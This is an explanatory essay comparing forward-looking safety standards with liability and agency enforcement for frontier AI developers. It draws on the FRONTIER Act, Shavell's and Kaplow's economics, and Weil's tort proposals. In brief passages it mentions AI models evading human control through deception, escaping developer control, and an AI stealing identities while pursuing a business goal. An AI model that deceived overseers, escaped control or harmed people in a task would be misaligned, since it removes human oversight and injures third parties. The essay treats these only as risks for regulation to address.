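# Forward-looking safety standards for frontier AI, compared with liability and after-the-fact enforcement

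## What a forward-looking safety standard is

A safety standard is a binding requirement that a government sets in advance and applies to every company in a defined class. Fire codes and crash-protection requirements for new cars are examples. For advanced AI, a safety standard might require every company that trains a very capable model to test it for dangerous abilities before release. The alternative is to let companies choose their own precautions and act against a company when something goes wrong. A court may then order the company to compensate the people it injured, or a government agency may fine it or make it change its practices. Governments usually combine the two approaches for hazardous products. As of early December 2026, the US Congress had not settled how far to rely on each for AI.

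The debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, not the many businesses that build products on top of someone else's model. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) influentially defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They chose the word "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions they proposed come before anyone knows what a model can do. Their examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon and evading human control through deception. They excluded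 narrow systems, such as one that only designs toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted laws suit those better.

They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation, and suggested a very high threshold of computing power as a first way to identify the models it should cover. Legislators have mostly used computing power too. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US House of Representatives, would cover foundation models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

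The harm at issue is also narrower than "AI harm" in general. Recent US bills and statutes focus on catastrophic risk, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A biased hiring tool or a defamatory chatbot answer falls outside this definition, however much it harms the person concerned.

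In the United States, the detail of such requirements usually comes from an agency, a specialised government body. Congress creates the agency by a statute that sets out what it may regulate and what powers it has. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes the main powers. Through rulemaking, an agency issues general rules with the force of law. It normally does this by notice and comment, in which it publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, invites public comments, responds to them, revises the proposal if warranted, and issues a final rule. Through adjudication, it applies existing law to a particular case. An agency can also investigate, using subpoenas and audits, and take enforcement action, such as issuing a warning or fine, negotiating a settlement, or suing in federal court.

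Liability is the duty to pay for harm caused. Someone who has suffered harm sues, and a court decides whether the developer must pay. The plaintiff has to show a concrete injury, so people generally cannot claim damages for a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. Sharma and Rozenshtein point out that agencies can act on potential or systemic risks even when there is no injured party.

### Before or after, general or case by case

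Legal controls on AI developers differ in timing and in generality. Timing is whether the government acts before or after harm occurs. Generality is whether a decision binds every developer in a class or settles the position of only one. Lawyers and economists often merge these distinctions by describing the choice as one between "ex ante regulation" (rules beforehand) and "ex post liability" (lawsuits afterwards), since the typical rule is both early and general and the typical lawsuit is both late and individual. A licence fits neither category because it is issued before any harm but applies to a single developer.

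| | Binds every developer in a class | Decides one developer's case |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the harm** | Safety standard | Licence decision |
| **After the conduct or the harm** | (almost nothing) | Agency enforcement case; lawsuit for damages |

Suppose the worry is that a model will help a non-expert make a biological weapon. A safety standard would require every developer it covers to test for that ability before release, whether or not anyone suspected its model in particular. Under a licensing system, officials would examine each company's model separately and decide whether the company may release it and on what conditions. An agency might begin an enforcement case after learning that a company had advertised safety tests it never ran. A lawsuit for damages would come only after an attack, and the victims or their families would have to show that the model contributed to it and that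 the developer is legally responsible.

The lower-left cell is nearly empty because rules ordinarily apply to future conduct. A government that responds to an accident with a new rule is acting before the next accident, and those who obeyed the old rules before the first accident face no penalty. An industry-wide levy to compensate victims would come closest to fitting this cell.

The categories in the table overlap. An agency can often bring an enforcement case over a breach that has injured no one, so "after" in the lower row sometimes means after the conduct but before any harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, a large developer that failed to publish its safety plan could owe up to $1 million for each day of delay, even if its models had never hurt anybody. Sharma and Rozenshtein note that an agency's published decisions in individual cases also give other companies guidance on how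 the law applies to them, although agencies are not bound by their own precedents in the way that courts are. And the prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful beforehand, which is the core of the economic case for liability.

The two distinctions still need to be kept apart, because people often use an argument about one to settle the other. The claim that some disasters are too large to wait for, if correct, is a reason to act early, but it supports a licence as much as a general standard. The claim that companies deserve to know their duties in advance, and to face the same duties as their competitors, supports general rules. It counts against both leaving everything to lawsuits and giving a licensing office wide discretion. Someone who wants a general standard in particular needs both arguments, or similar ones.

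### Three meanings of "standard"

The word "standard" causes trouble of its own, because people in this debate use it for three different things.

The word "standard" can mean a binding requirement, as above, or a technical standard, which is a specification that a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes and that companies may follow or ignore. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes similar guidance. Sharma and Rozenshtein class NIST's output as "soft law" because it influences industry and many companies adopt it, even though NIST has no power to make rules or punish anyone. A technical standard becomes compulsory only if a law or regulation adopts it.

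Lawyers also use "standard" to mean a loosely worded legal test. They would call a speed limit of 30 miles an hour a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care a standard. Drivers know the speed limit in advance, but they learn for certain what reasonable care required on a wet night only if there is a crash and a court rules on it. Much of liability law relies on such tests, so a standard in this sense may get most of its content after the harm, when a judge or jury considers what a careful AI developer would have done. Because the word has several meanings, it can be true at once that AI companies already face a standard, that industry is writing standards, and that Congress has failed to set one.

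A single statute can contain all three. The FRONTIER Act would impose a binding duty on large developers to write and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework would have to explain how the developer incorporates widely accepted national, international and industry methods, which could include technical standards. The Act's central test would require the very largest developers' precautions to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is loose, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a given model passes.

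From here on, "standard" on its own means only the binding requirement.

### The 2023 proposal

Much of the debate over what a standard for frontier AI should contain follows a list that Anderljung and colleagues drew up in 2023. The group of 24 included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They gave three reasons why frontier models need regulation of their own. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the developer's safeguards. All three are reasons to intervene early, because in each case the developer may be unable to fix the problem later.

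They proposed four requirements as a minimum:

- Before release, the developer assesses the model's risks, testing both for dangerous capabilities and for how well people can control it.
- Outside experts scrutinise the model independently, which should make the assessment more rigorous and the developer more accountable to the public.
- The results determine whether and how the developer releases the model, following a standardised protocol. The answer may be release without restriction, no release at all, or, in many cases, release with safeguards, such as extra training that makes the model more likely to refuse risky instructions.
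- After release, the developer watches for new information about what the model can do. If something significant turns up, it repeats the assessment and updates the safeguards.

The last item is included because a model's abilities can grow after release, as users and researchers find techniques that get more out of it. Anderljung and colleagues also listed stricter practices that they thought frontier models might come to need, such as assessing risk before training starts and avoiding large jumps in capability from one generation to the next. They considered these practices too immature to require yet.

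The proposal separated the content of the requirements from the means of securing compliance. The first "building block" was writing the standards. The second was giving regulators visibility through registration, reporting duties and whistleblower protection. The third was compliance, for which the paper set out several options: voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that could identify and punish breaches, and licences for releasing frontier models or possibly for developing them. The four requirements could therefore serve as a general standard or as the conditions of an individual licence, or they could remain voluntary, although the paper argued that self-regulation would probably be inadequate. It also acknowledged that overregulation could stifle innovation and that government could move too slowly for the technology.

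### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed bipartisan attempt to put such requirements into US federal law is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, H.R. 9925. Rep. Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Rep. Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it grew out of a wider package, the Great American AI Act. The two sponsors had already circulated a discussion draft in June. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft would have displaced state AI laws for three years and that one safety group criticised it as too weak. Under the July bill, a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to issue rules, through notice and comment,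 on the minimum content of safety frameworks. Large developers would have to write, publish and follow these frameworks and pay for a yearly independent audit. The very largest would also undergo continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

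The bill therefore occupies several cells of the grid. Its framework rules and emergency orders both apply before harm occurs, but the rules are general while an emergency order concerns one developer. Penalties follow a breach. Large developers would have to register, but not obtain a license, before developing or operating a frontier model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, they would file names, addresses, ownership and contacts and pay a fee, and no official would judge the model's safety at that point. The sponsors argued for the bill partly on grounds of uniformity. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", and Trahan promised a single national standard. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor,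 called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step.

As of early December 2026 the Act is not law. LegiScan's record of the bill, *US HB9925* (2026), showed that by September 9 it had only been referred to two House committees, on the day it was introduced. Subramanyam had been pressing for a markup that month, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. But by mid-September the window for Congress to act on AI before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, although a few senators were still trying. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*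 (2026) describes AI bills as still waiting in committee, with Democrats about to take the majority in both chambers in January. If the FRONTIER Act isn't law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and someone will have to introduce it again.

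## When to set standards in advance and when to rely on liability

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause already has a reason to be careful. Anyone who proposes a safety standard like those in the FRONTIER Act has to show that this incentive is too weak or that it pushes developers in the wrong direction. Economists have debated the choice between standards and liability since the 1970s, mostly in relation to car accidents, pollution and dangerous products.

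The case for lawsuits rests on a result that *liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) traces to a 1973 paper by John Brown. If a company spends x on precautions, an accident that would do harm h has probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the average harm. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes faces the same expected cost, so the spending that minimizes its own cost also minimizes society's, without any official having to know what the precautions are.

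Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Negligence leads to the same level of care as strict liability if the court sets the required level correctly, because a company that falls just short pays for all the harm and one that meets it pays nothing. But under negligence the court has to judge the company's precautions, whereas under strict liability it only has to establish the harm and who caused it.

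### Shavell's four factors

This result fails if the company cannot pay, or if nobody sues it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, devised a test for choosing between liability and regulation that takes such failures into account. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, he named four factors:

- whether companies or the government know more about the risk
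- whether a company could pay in full for the harm it might do
- whether it might escape suit
- what each system costs to run

The case for liability is stronger when companies know more than regulators, because liability lets companies choose their own precautions. Regulation has the advantage when companies could not pay for the harm they cause or might escape being sued, since it applies whatever a company is worth and whether or not anyone sues. Liability also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only after harm occurs.

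Shavell thought that existing law roughly followed this pattern. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), his example of a case for liability is someone who chops down a tree in the backyard and hits the neighbour's garage. No agency could know much about that particular tree, the person can afford to pay for the damage, and it is clear who caused it. His examples of cases for regulation include nuclear accidents and widespread exposure to asbestos, where the losses could exceed everything the company owns or victims might be unable to trace their harm to the company. Frontier AI shares features with both kinds of case, because developers know their own models much better than officials do, but the worst harms could be on the scale of a nuclear accident.

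### When a developer cannot pay

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and precautions costing $1 billion would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precautions would reduce the expected harm from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, a net gain to society of $1.5 billion, so the developer ought to take them.

Now suppose the developer is worth $100 billion, so it cannot lose more than that, however large the judgment against it. In Shavell's notation, it minimises x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}, where y is its assets and q is the chance that it will be held liable for the harm. Even if q is 1, the precautions save it only half a percent of $100 billion, or $0.5 billion. If q is 0.5, the saving falls to $0.25 billion.

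| | Can pay in full, certain to be liable | Worth $100 billion, certain to be liable | Worth $100 billion, liable half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damages without precautions | $5 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected damages with precautions | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Saving to the developer | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Spends $1 billion on precautions? | Yes | No | No |

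With these figures, a developer certain to be liable would need at least $200 billion before the precautions paid for themselves, and one with an even chance of escaping would need $400 billion. The relevant sum is what a court could collect after the disaster. A company's stock-market value beforehand is a poor guide to it, since customers and investors would probably desert a developer whose model had just helped someone kill thousands of people. Judges may also stop short of the full amount. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that courts sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. (Tort law is the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation.)

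The argument that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause applies to very large harms. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk begins at $1 billion in property damage, which a developer worth $100 billion could pay. Inability to pay is therefore a reason to set standards for harms far above that threshold, but standards for incidents near it mostly need a different justification.

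### When a developer escapes suit

Developers can also escape liability for smaller harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, or whose system it was. Other companies may have modified the model or built a product on it, which makes it harder to say who is responsible. A court may also decide that the criminal's misuse was unforeseeable and not hold the developer liable. States have taken different views of gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect that they could split over AI in the same way. The largest harms may be easier to trace, because a mass-casualty attack would bring a serious investigation, unlike a stolen password, but the victims would still have to show that the model had made a difference.

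Courts can raise damages to make up for the chance that a company escapes liability, but only if the company can pay them. Shavell shows that if a company is held liable for a harm h with probability q, damages of h/q restore its incentive to take care. If courts catch a developer half the time, damages should therefore be twice the harm. For a $40 billion harm, that means $80 billion, which the developer in the example could pay. For a $500 billion harm, it means $1 trillion, but the developer would lose the same $100 billion as before, because that is all it has.

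### Who knows more about the risk

A standard avoids both difficulties, but the regulator has to know what to require. In Shavell's model, each company knows how much harm its own activity could do, while the regulator knows only how such harms vary across the industry. The regulator therefore sets one level of care for every company, and the best level is the one that suits a company of average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little.

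Suppose two developers could each halve a 1% chance of disaster by spending $1 billion. A disaster at the first would cost $500 billion, as before, so its precautions would prevent $2.5 billion in expected harm. The second has a less capable model that could do at most $100 billion of harm, so its precautions would prevent only $0.5 billion. A uniform rule covering both would cost $2 billion and prevent $3 billion in expected harm, a net gain of $1 billion. A regulator who could tell the developers apart would exempt the second and gain $1.5 billion. The waste grows with each additional low-risk developer the rule covers. With three for every dangerous one, the rule's benefits only equal its costs, and with four it does net harm. The value of a uniform rule therefore depends heavily on where legislators set the coverage threshold.

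If both developers could pay damages in full, liability would lead each to the right decision. The dangerous one would take the precautions because they would save it $2.5 billion in expected damages, and the safer one would decide against them because they would save it only $0.5 billion. But if each developer is worth $100 billion, the precautions save each of them $0.5 billion, and neither takes them. Liability then loses its advantage over a uniform rule, which was that it treated the dangerous developer differently from the safer one. More generally, in Shavell's model, regulation does better than liability when companies have few assets relative to the harm, often escape suit, or all pose much the same risk.

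Developers also may not know more than governments about everything that matters. They know how they trained a model and what their internal tests found, but governments may know more about which steps in making a biological weapon are hard, because much of that knowledge is secret. Shavell extends the model to cases where only the regulator knows some fact that affects every company's risk, and cannot easily convey it. If companies underestimate their risk as a result, they take too little care even when they could pay all the damages. Suppose the developer in the first example believes that its chance of disaster is 0.1%, when it is really 1%. It then expects the precautions to save only $0.25 billion in damages, even if it has unlimited assets and is certain to be held liable.

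### What each system costs to run

Liability is usually presumed to cost less to run than regulation. Shavell reports estimates that litigation costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, but those costs arise only after harm, whereas a regulator has to pay its staff every year. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* similarly argues that, for very unlikely events, lawsuits may be cheaper than developing and enforcing regulations.

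Of the four factors, this one seems to me the least important for frontier AI. An AI catastrophe might well count as very unlikely, which would be a reason to wait if the sums were close, but they are not close in the example above, where one developer's failure to take precautions costs society $1.5 billion. Frontier developers are also cheaper to supervise than, say, restaurants, because there are only a handful of them.

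### The case for liability as the main tool

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that liability has limits but would still build AI governance around it. He was replying to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had given tort law a subsidiary role. Weil argues that developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable models, while most of the risk falls on people who had no say. He says making developers pay for the harm corrects this mismatch directly.

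*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that disagreement about the risk is a reason to rely on liability. A safety standard imposes costs at once, so the people who adopt it need to agree roughly on how large the risk is. Some researchers think catastrophe is likely and close, while others think the worry is overblown. Weil expects the political process to turn this disagreement into rules that are either too weak to matter or too strict. Liability doesn't require such agreement, because a developer pays only for the damage its models do.

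Liability also makes use of what developers know. Having to pay for accidents gives a company a reason to look for risks that no regulator has thought of, whereas a detailed requirement gives it little reason to do more than comply. The company might change the design of its model, spend more on understanding how the model works internally, or test it for longer before release. The incentive continues after release, when a licensing office would already have given its approval.

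Weil wants much of this liability to be strict, because courts ask rather narrow questions about negligence. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built that kind of model. In Shavell's formal version of the argument, a company that takes due care escapes liability for the accidents that still happen, so it carries on its activity past the point where the benefits cover the remaining harm. He notes that the same problem affects research and development, which courts find hard to judge.

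The law already imposes strict liability for activities it considers abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development with them. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably treat it as abnormally dangerous too, but point out that courts are reluctant to add activities to this category. Legislatures could also impose strict liability. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases in which an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, such as stealing identities when asked to start a profitable business. The developer would be liable if neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen the conduct. The victim would not have to identify a precaution that the developer had neglected.

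### Damages for near misses and compulsory insurance

None of this helps when a harm is too large to pay for. Weil's best-known proposal, which he explained on the podcast AXRP in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), would address this by changing tort law to let people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. The court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to make the developer pay for the larger disaster it had risked.

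In the earlier example, the developer worth $100 billion poses a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster. It couldn't pay $400 billion of that harm, so the expected shortfall is $4 billion. Suppose the model also has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion incident that reveals the same flaw, and that the precautions would halve this chance too. If a court added $40 billion in punitive damages to the $1 billion of harm, it would recover the missing $4 billion on average. The developer could afford the award, and its total expected saving from the precautions would rise to $2.55 billion, which is enough for it to take them.

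The proposal relies on a near miss happening before any disaster does. It also brings back the disagreement that liability was supposed to avoid, because the jury in this example must estimate the probability and size of a disaster that did not happen. The jury would have a real incident to examine, which is more evidence than a legislature has today. But people who now disagree about whether the risk is 1% or one in a million might still disagree afterwards, and the award would depend on who was right. A theoretical model by Chen et al. partly supports the idea. They find that raising AI liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can make society better off, but that regulation can do better when the aim is to direct research toward reducing extreme risks.

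Insurance can also cover damages larger than a developer's assets, and Weil lists insurance requirements among the measures that a federal law could coordinate with liability. If the developer had to buy cover for the full $500 billion, a fair premium would be $5 billion without the precautions and $2.5 billion with them. Taking the precautions would save the developer $2.5 billion on premiums immediately, without it having to consider a remote lawsuit. Insurance cannot replace liability here, because the insurer pays only if the developer is liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) raised this objection to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs.

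Finding an insurer is difficult. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that insurers usually cap what they will pay, and may be unable to price a risk that is both unprecedented and of very uncertain size. An insurer can also run out of money. Premiums reward precautions only if the insurer can observe them. Shavell shows that when insurers cannot observe care, companies typically end up with partial cover and take less care than they should. To set the right premium for a frontier model, an insurer would therefore need reliable safety tests, just as a regulator would. The United States has required insurance for a comparable risk, civilian nuclear power, but it needed a special statute, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, to establish the scheme.

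### Objections to waiting for lawsuits

Even where a developer could pay, the prospect of a lawsuit affects its behavior only through what its managers believe about the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the likely outcome to the winner's curse in an auction, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize. Similarly, the company that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates its own risk. Society does not need to agree on the size of the risk before it can hold developers liable, as Weil rightly argues, but under liability each developer makes its own estimate, and the most optimistic ones will take the fewest precautions. A general requirement to test for dangerous capabilities applies to optimistic developers too. I find this the strongest of the objections to relying on liability, because it doesn't depend on the size of the harm or on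 anything going wrong in court.

Negligence liability can also discourage developers from finding out about risks. A company that investigates a danger and writes down what it finds creates evidence for a future plaintiff, so its lawyers may prefer it not to look. This weakens the claim that liability makes the best use of developers' knowledge. Strict liability would remove most of the problem, since the developer would have to pay whether or not it knew about the danger. A legal duty to run the tests and record the results would also remove most of it.

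A liability claim can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and because parties settle most claims, judges have few chances to explain what the law requires. Frontier models change much faster than that, so a developer choosing its precautions today gets little help from a court decision made years later. Van der Merwe and colleagues do see an advantage in deciding each case on its facts after the event, when a regulator might still be working from an outdated list.

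In the extreme case, a catastrophe could destroy the developer or the courts, leaving nobody able to sue. A developer that foresees this has no reason to fear a lawsuit or criminal penalties afterwards. Only measures that affect it earlier can change its behaviour, such as a standard, an insurance premium or damages for a near miss.

Weil himself points to another gap in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, where he describes safety research as a public good, like most information. If one developer discovers a better way to keep models under control, its competitors can use it too. Liability rewards the developer for avoiding its own accidents but not for helping competitors avoid theirs, so the developer will still do too little of this research. A safety standard doesn't obviously solve this either, because it could require developers to use existing methods, but developing new ones may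 require public funding.

Other critics think liability would deter too much. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that special liability rules for AI would discourage people from using it and favour well-funded companies over start-ups and nonprofits. Weil answers that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still invest in it after paying for the harm. This answer is incomplete because developers don't receive all the benefits of their work, so a company that has to pay for all the harm may hold back a product whose benefits outweigh its harms. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer see this as an argument for safety standards. They suggest that where innovation is worth more to society than to the innovator, the government should assess firms' risks in advance, set standards accordingly, and reduce or remove liability for firms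 that comply.

### When it pays to specify the law in advance

A legislature that decides to act early still has to choose how specific to make the law. If it only required developers to take "reasonable precautions", nobody would know what that meant until a court or an agency applied it. Louis Kaplow, also of Harvard Law School, analysed this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), where "standards" means loosely worded tests of this kind.

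Rules cost more to write than loose tests, because somebody has to do the research first, but they cost less to use. Under a loose test, each company has to work out what the law probably requires, and each court has to work it out again. A rule is written once and saves money each time someone relies on it, so a rule that costs F to write and saves s per use pays for itself after F/s uses. People also comply better with law they can look up. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) illustrates the tradeoff with dry cleaners. A government that wants them to dispose of chemicals safely should specify how, since there are thousands of them and few could do the science themselves. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, it may be better to prohibit dangerous disposal and leave the details to a court.

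Kaplow's point about frequency concerns how often people face a question, not how many cases reach a court. Every frontier AI developer must decide what counts as adequate testing with each new model. As with the rare chemical, the number of occasions may be small, because there are few developers and their models differ from year to year. But the answer is expensive to work out and a mistake could do great harm, so the benefit of a rule on each occasion may be large enough to justify one. This favours spelling out things that come up with every model, such as which dangerous abilities to test for, and using looser wording for situations that may arise once or never.

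Courts turn loose tests into rules over time by setting precedents. Kaplow doubts that waiting for precedents is a good way to learn, because a single case supplies only one data point and it may be more efficient to commission a study at the outset. This argument is stronger for AI catastrophes than for his examples, because the data point would be a catastrophe. He also argues that uncertainty is no reason to leave the law vague. A rule is less valuable if it may be revised, but it can still guide people in the meantime. He observes that heavily regulated fields such as tax and the environment hardly change more slowly than negligence law.

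The FRONTIER Act mixes the two approaches. Its rules on what a safety framework must contain would give developers guidance before they act. Its requirement of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" would give them much less, even though Congress would have enacted it before any harm. A developer could still find out whether its precautions were adequate in time to change them if an independent verifier applied that test early enough. If the first authoritative answer came in a penalty case, the requirement would have many of the drawbacks of a lawsuit.

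### Using both

Most dangerous industries are subject to both regulation and liability, although economists long treated the two as alternatives. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; final version 1990) found that companies' uncertainty about how much care a court will require is reason enough to combine them, even if no company would go bankrupt or escape suit.

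In their model, a company chooses a level of precaution x, which costs C(x). The expected accident cost is A(x), and R(x) is the chance that a court will find the precautions insufficient. The company minimises C(x) + A(x)R(x). Suppose it considers taking slightly less than the ideal level of care. It would keep the whole saving but bear only part of the extra harm, because it would be liable only some of the time. But taking less care would also make a finding of liability more likely. If courts are fairly predictable, a small cut in care raises that likelihood a lot, so companies are cautious and may even take too much care. If courts are very unpredictable, a small cut hardly changes the likelihood, and companies take too little care.

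A legal minimum helps when a company would otherwise take too little care, because the company then knows that no court will accept anything lower. It responds by taking more care, possibly more than the minimum requires. The minimum does harm when the company's precautions are already excessive, because it adds to them. The theory therefore supports combining safety standards with liability only under certain conditions, including great uncertainty about what courts will demand. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as their example of a new technology with that uncertainty. Frontier AI fits at least as well, since courts have hardly begun to say what care a developer of general-purpose models owes.

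They also concluded that when liability applies as well, the government should set the minimum below the ideal level of care, a result they called "startling". Uncertainty about the courts will push companies above the minimum, so setting it at the ideal level would lead them to take more care than is ideal.

Shavell reaches a similar conclusion by another route, but with an exception that matters for AI: when liability is weak enough, adding it to regulation makes no difference. In his numerical example, the harm companies could cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and a regulator working without liability would require each company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, the best minimum falls to $70, because most companies will spend more than that to avoid damages. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of suit, it rises to $76. With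 $60,000 and a 50% chance, it is back at $86.12, because liability is then too weak to make any company do more than the regulator requires.

In that last case, the most dangerous company still expects to pay 30% of the harm it causes, while the developer in the right-hand column of the earlier table expects to pay 10%. If those figures are roughly right for the worst AI disasters, a legislature cannot set a lenient minimum standard for those disasters and rely on lawsuits to make up the difference. It has more room to do so for harms near the $1 billion line, where a large developer could pay and might well have to.

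## What agencies and courts can do without general standards

Congress has set no minimum standard for frontier AI, but agencies and state attorneys general can still apply older statutes to AI developers one case at a time. These statutes ban unfair business practices, defective products and exports that threaten national security. If enough cases have similar outcomes, other developers may change their behaviour almost as they would under a written rule.

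### Making policy through single cases

When an agency adjudicates a company's case, it may rely partly on a principle it has never stated before. It applies the principle to that company at once and cites it in later cases, so competitors' lawyers read the decision closely.

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the US Supreme Court let an agency act against people who had broken no existing rule. The managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. Nobody proved fraud, but the SEC refused to let the managers convert these shares into stock in the new company, and required them to give the shares up at cost plus 4% interest. The Court rejected this decision in 1943 because the SEC had based it on court precedents that didn't support it. The SEC then reached the same result from its own experience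 with reorganisations, and this time the Court upheld it. The majority thought agencies should make new policy by general rule as far as possible. But it left the choice between rules and individual orders to their "informed discretion", since an agency may face a problem it did not foresee or does not yet understand well enough to write a rule.

*NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974) extended this freedom to changes of policy. A union wanted to represent 25 buyers in the purchasing department of an aerospace plant, and a lower court had held that the National Labor Relations Board could reverse its earlier position on such employees only through rulemaking. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that buyers' duties varied so much between companies that the Board could sensibly look at them case by case. However, it suggested that an agency might abuse its discretion if it imposed fines or damages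 on people who had relied in good faith on its earlier statements. In *Ford Motor Co. v. FTC* (1981), a federal appeals court in California went further and required a rule where an agency was using one car dealer's case to change the law for a whole industry, but few courts have followed it.

An agency can open a case against a single frontier AI developer within days of learning about a problem, whereas notice-and-comment rulemaking often takes more than a year. It can also examine what that developer did with one model, without having to guess what the next generation of models will look like. Because there are so few frontier developers, two or three cases might reach most of the industry.

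The first company to face a case bears most of the burden, since it learns what the law required only after it has acted. Its competitors can continue the same practices until the agency brings cases against them, which it may never do. Outsiders such as biosecurity experts and small developers can comment on a proposed rule but have no right to take part in another company's case. These objections matter less if the agency publishes its reasons and applies them in later cases.

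### How settlements come to serve as rules

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has regulated data security mostly through settlements. It enforces a statutory ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if, for example, a company promises encryption that it doesn't use. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Since the early 2000s the FTC has accused dozens of companies of protecting customers' data badly, and nearly all of them settled.

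The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that these settlements work much like court precedents. The FTC publishes each complaint, which lists what the company did wrong, and the order, which lists what it must do now. Lawyers advising other companies use these lists as a guide to what the agency expects. The FTC encouraged this in 2015 with *Start with Security*, a guide for businesses based on lessons from more than 50 cases. Wyndham, a hotel company that hackers had breached three times, argued that it had no fair warning of what the law required. A federal appeals court rejected that argument the same year, noting that Wyndham could have consulted the FTC's earlier complaints.

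A settlement binds only the company that signs it, but it gives the agency more power over that company. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties if the company breaches an order, and its orders often last 20 years. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaching a 2012 order.

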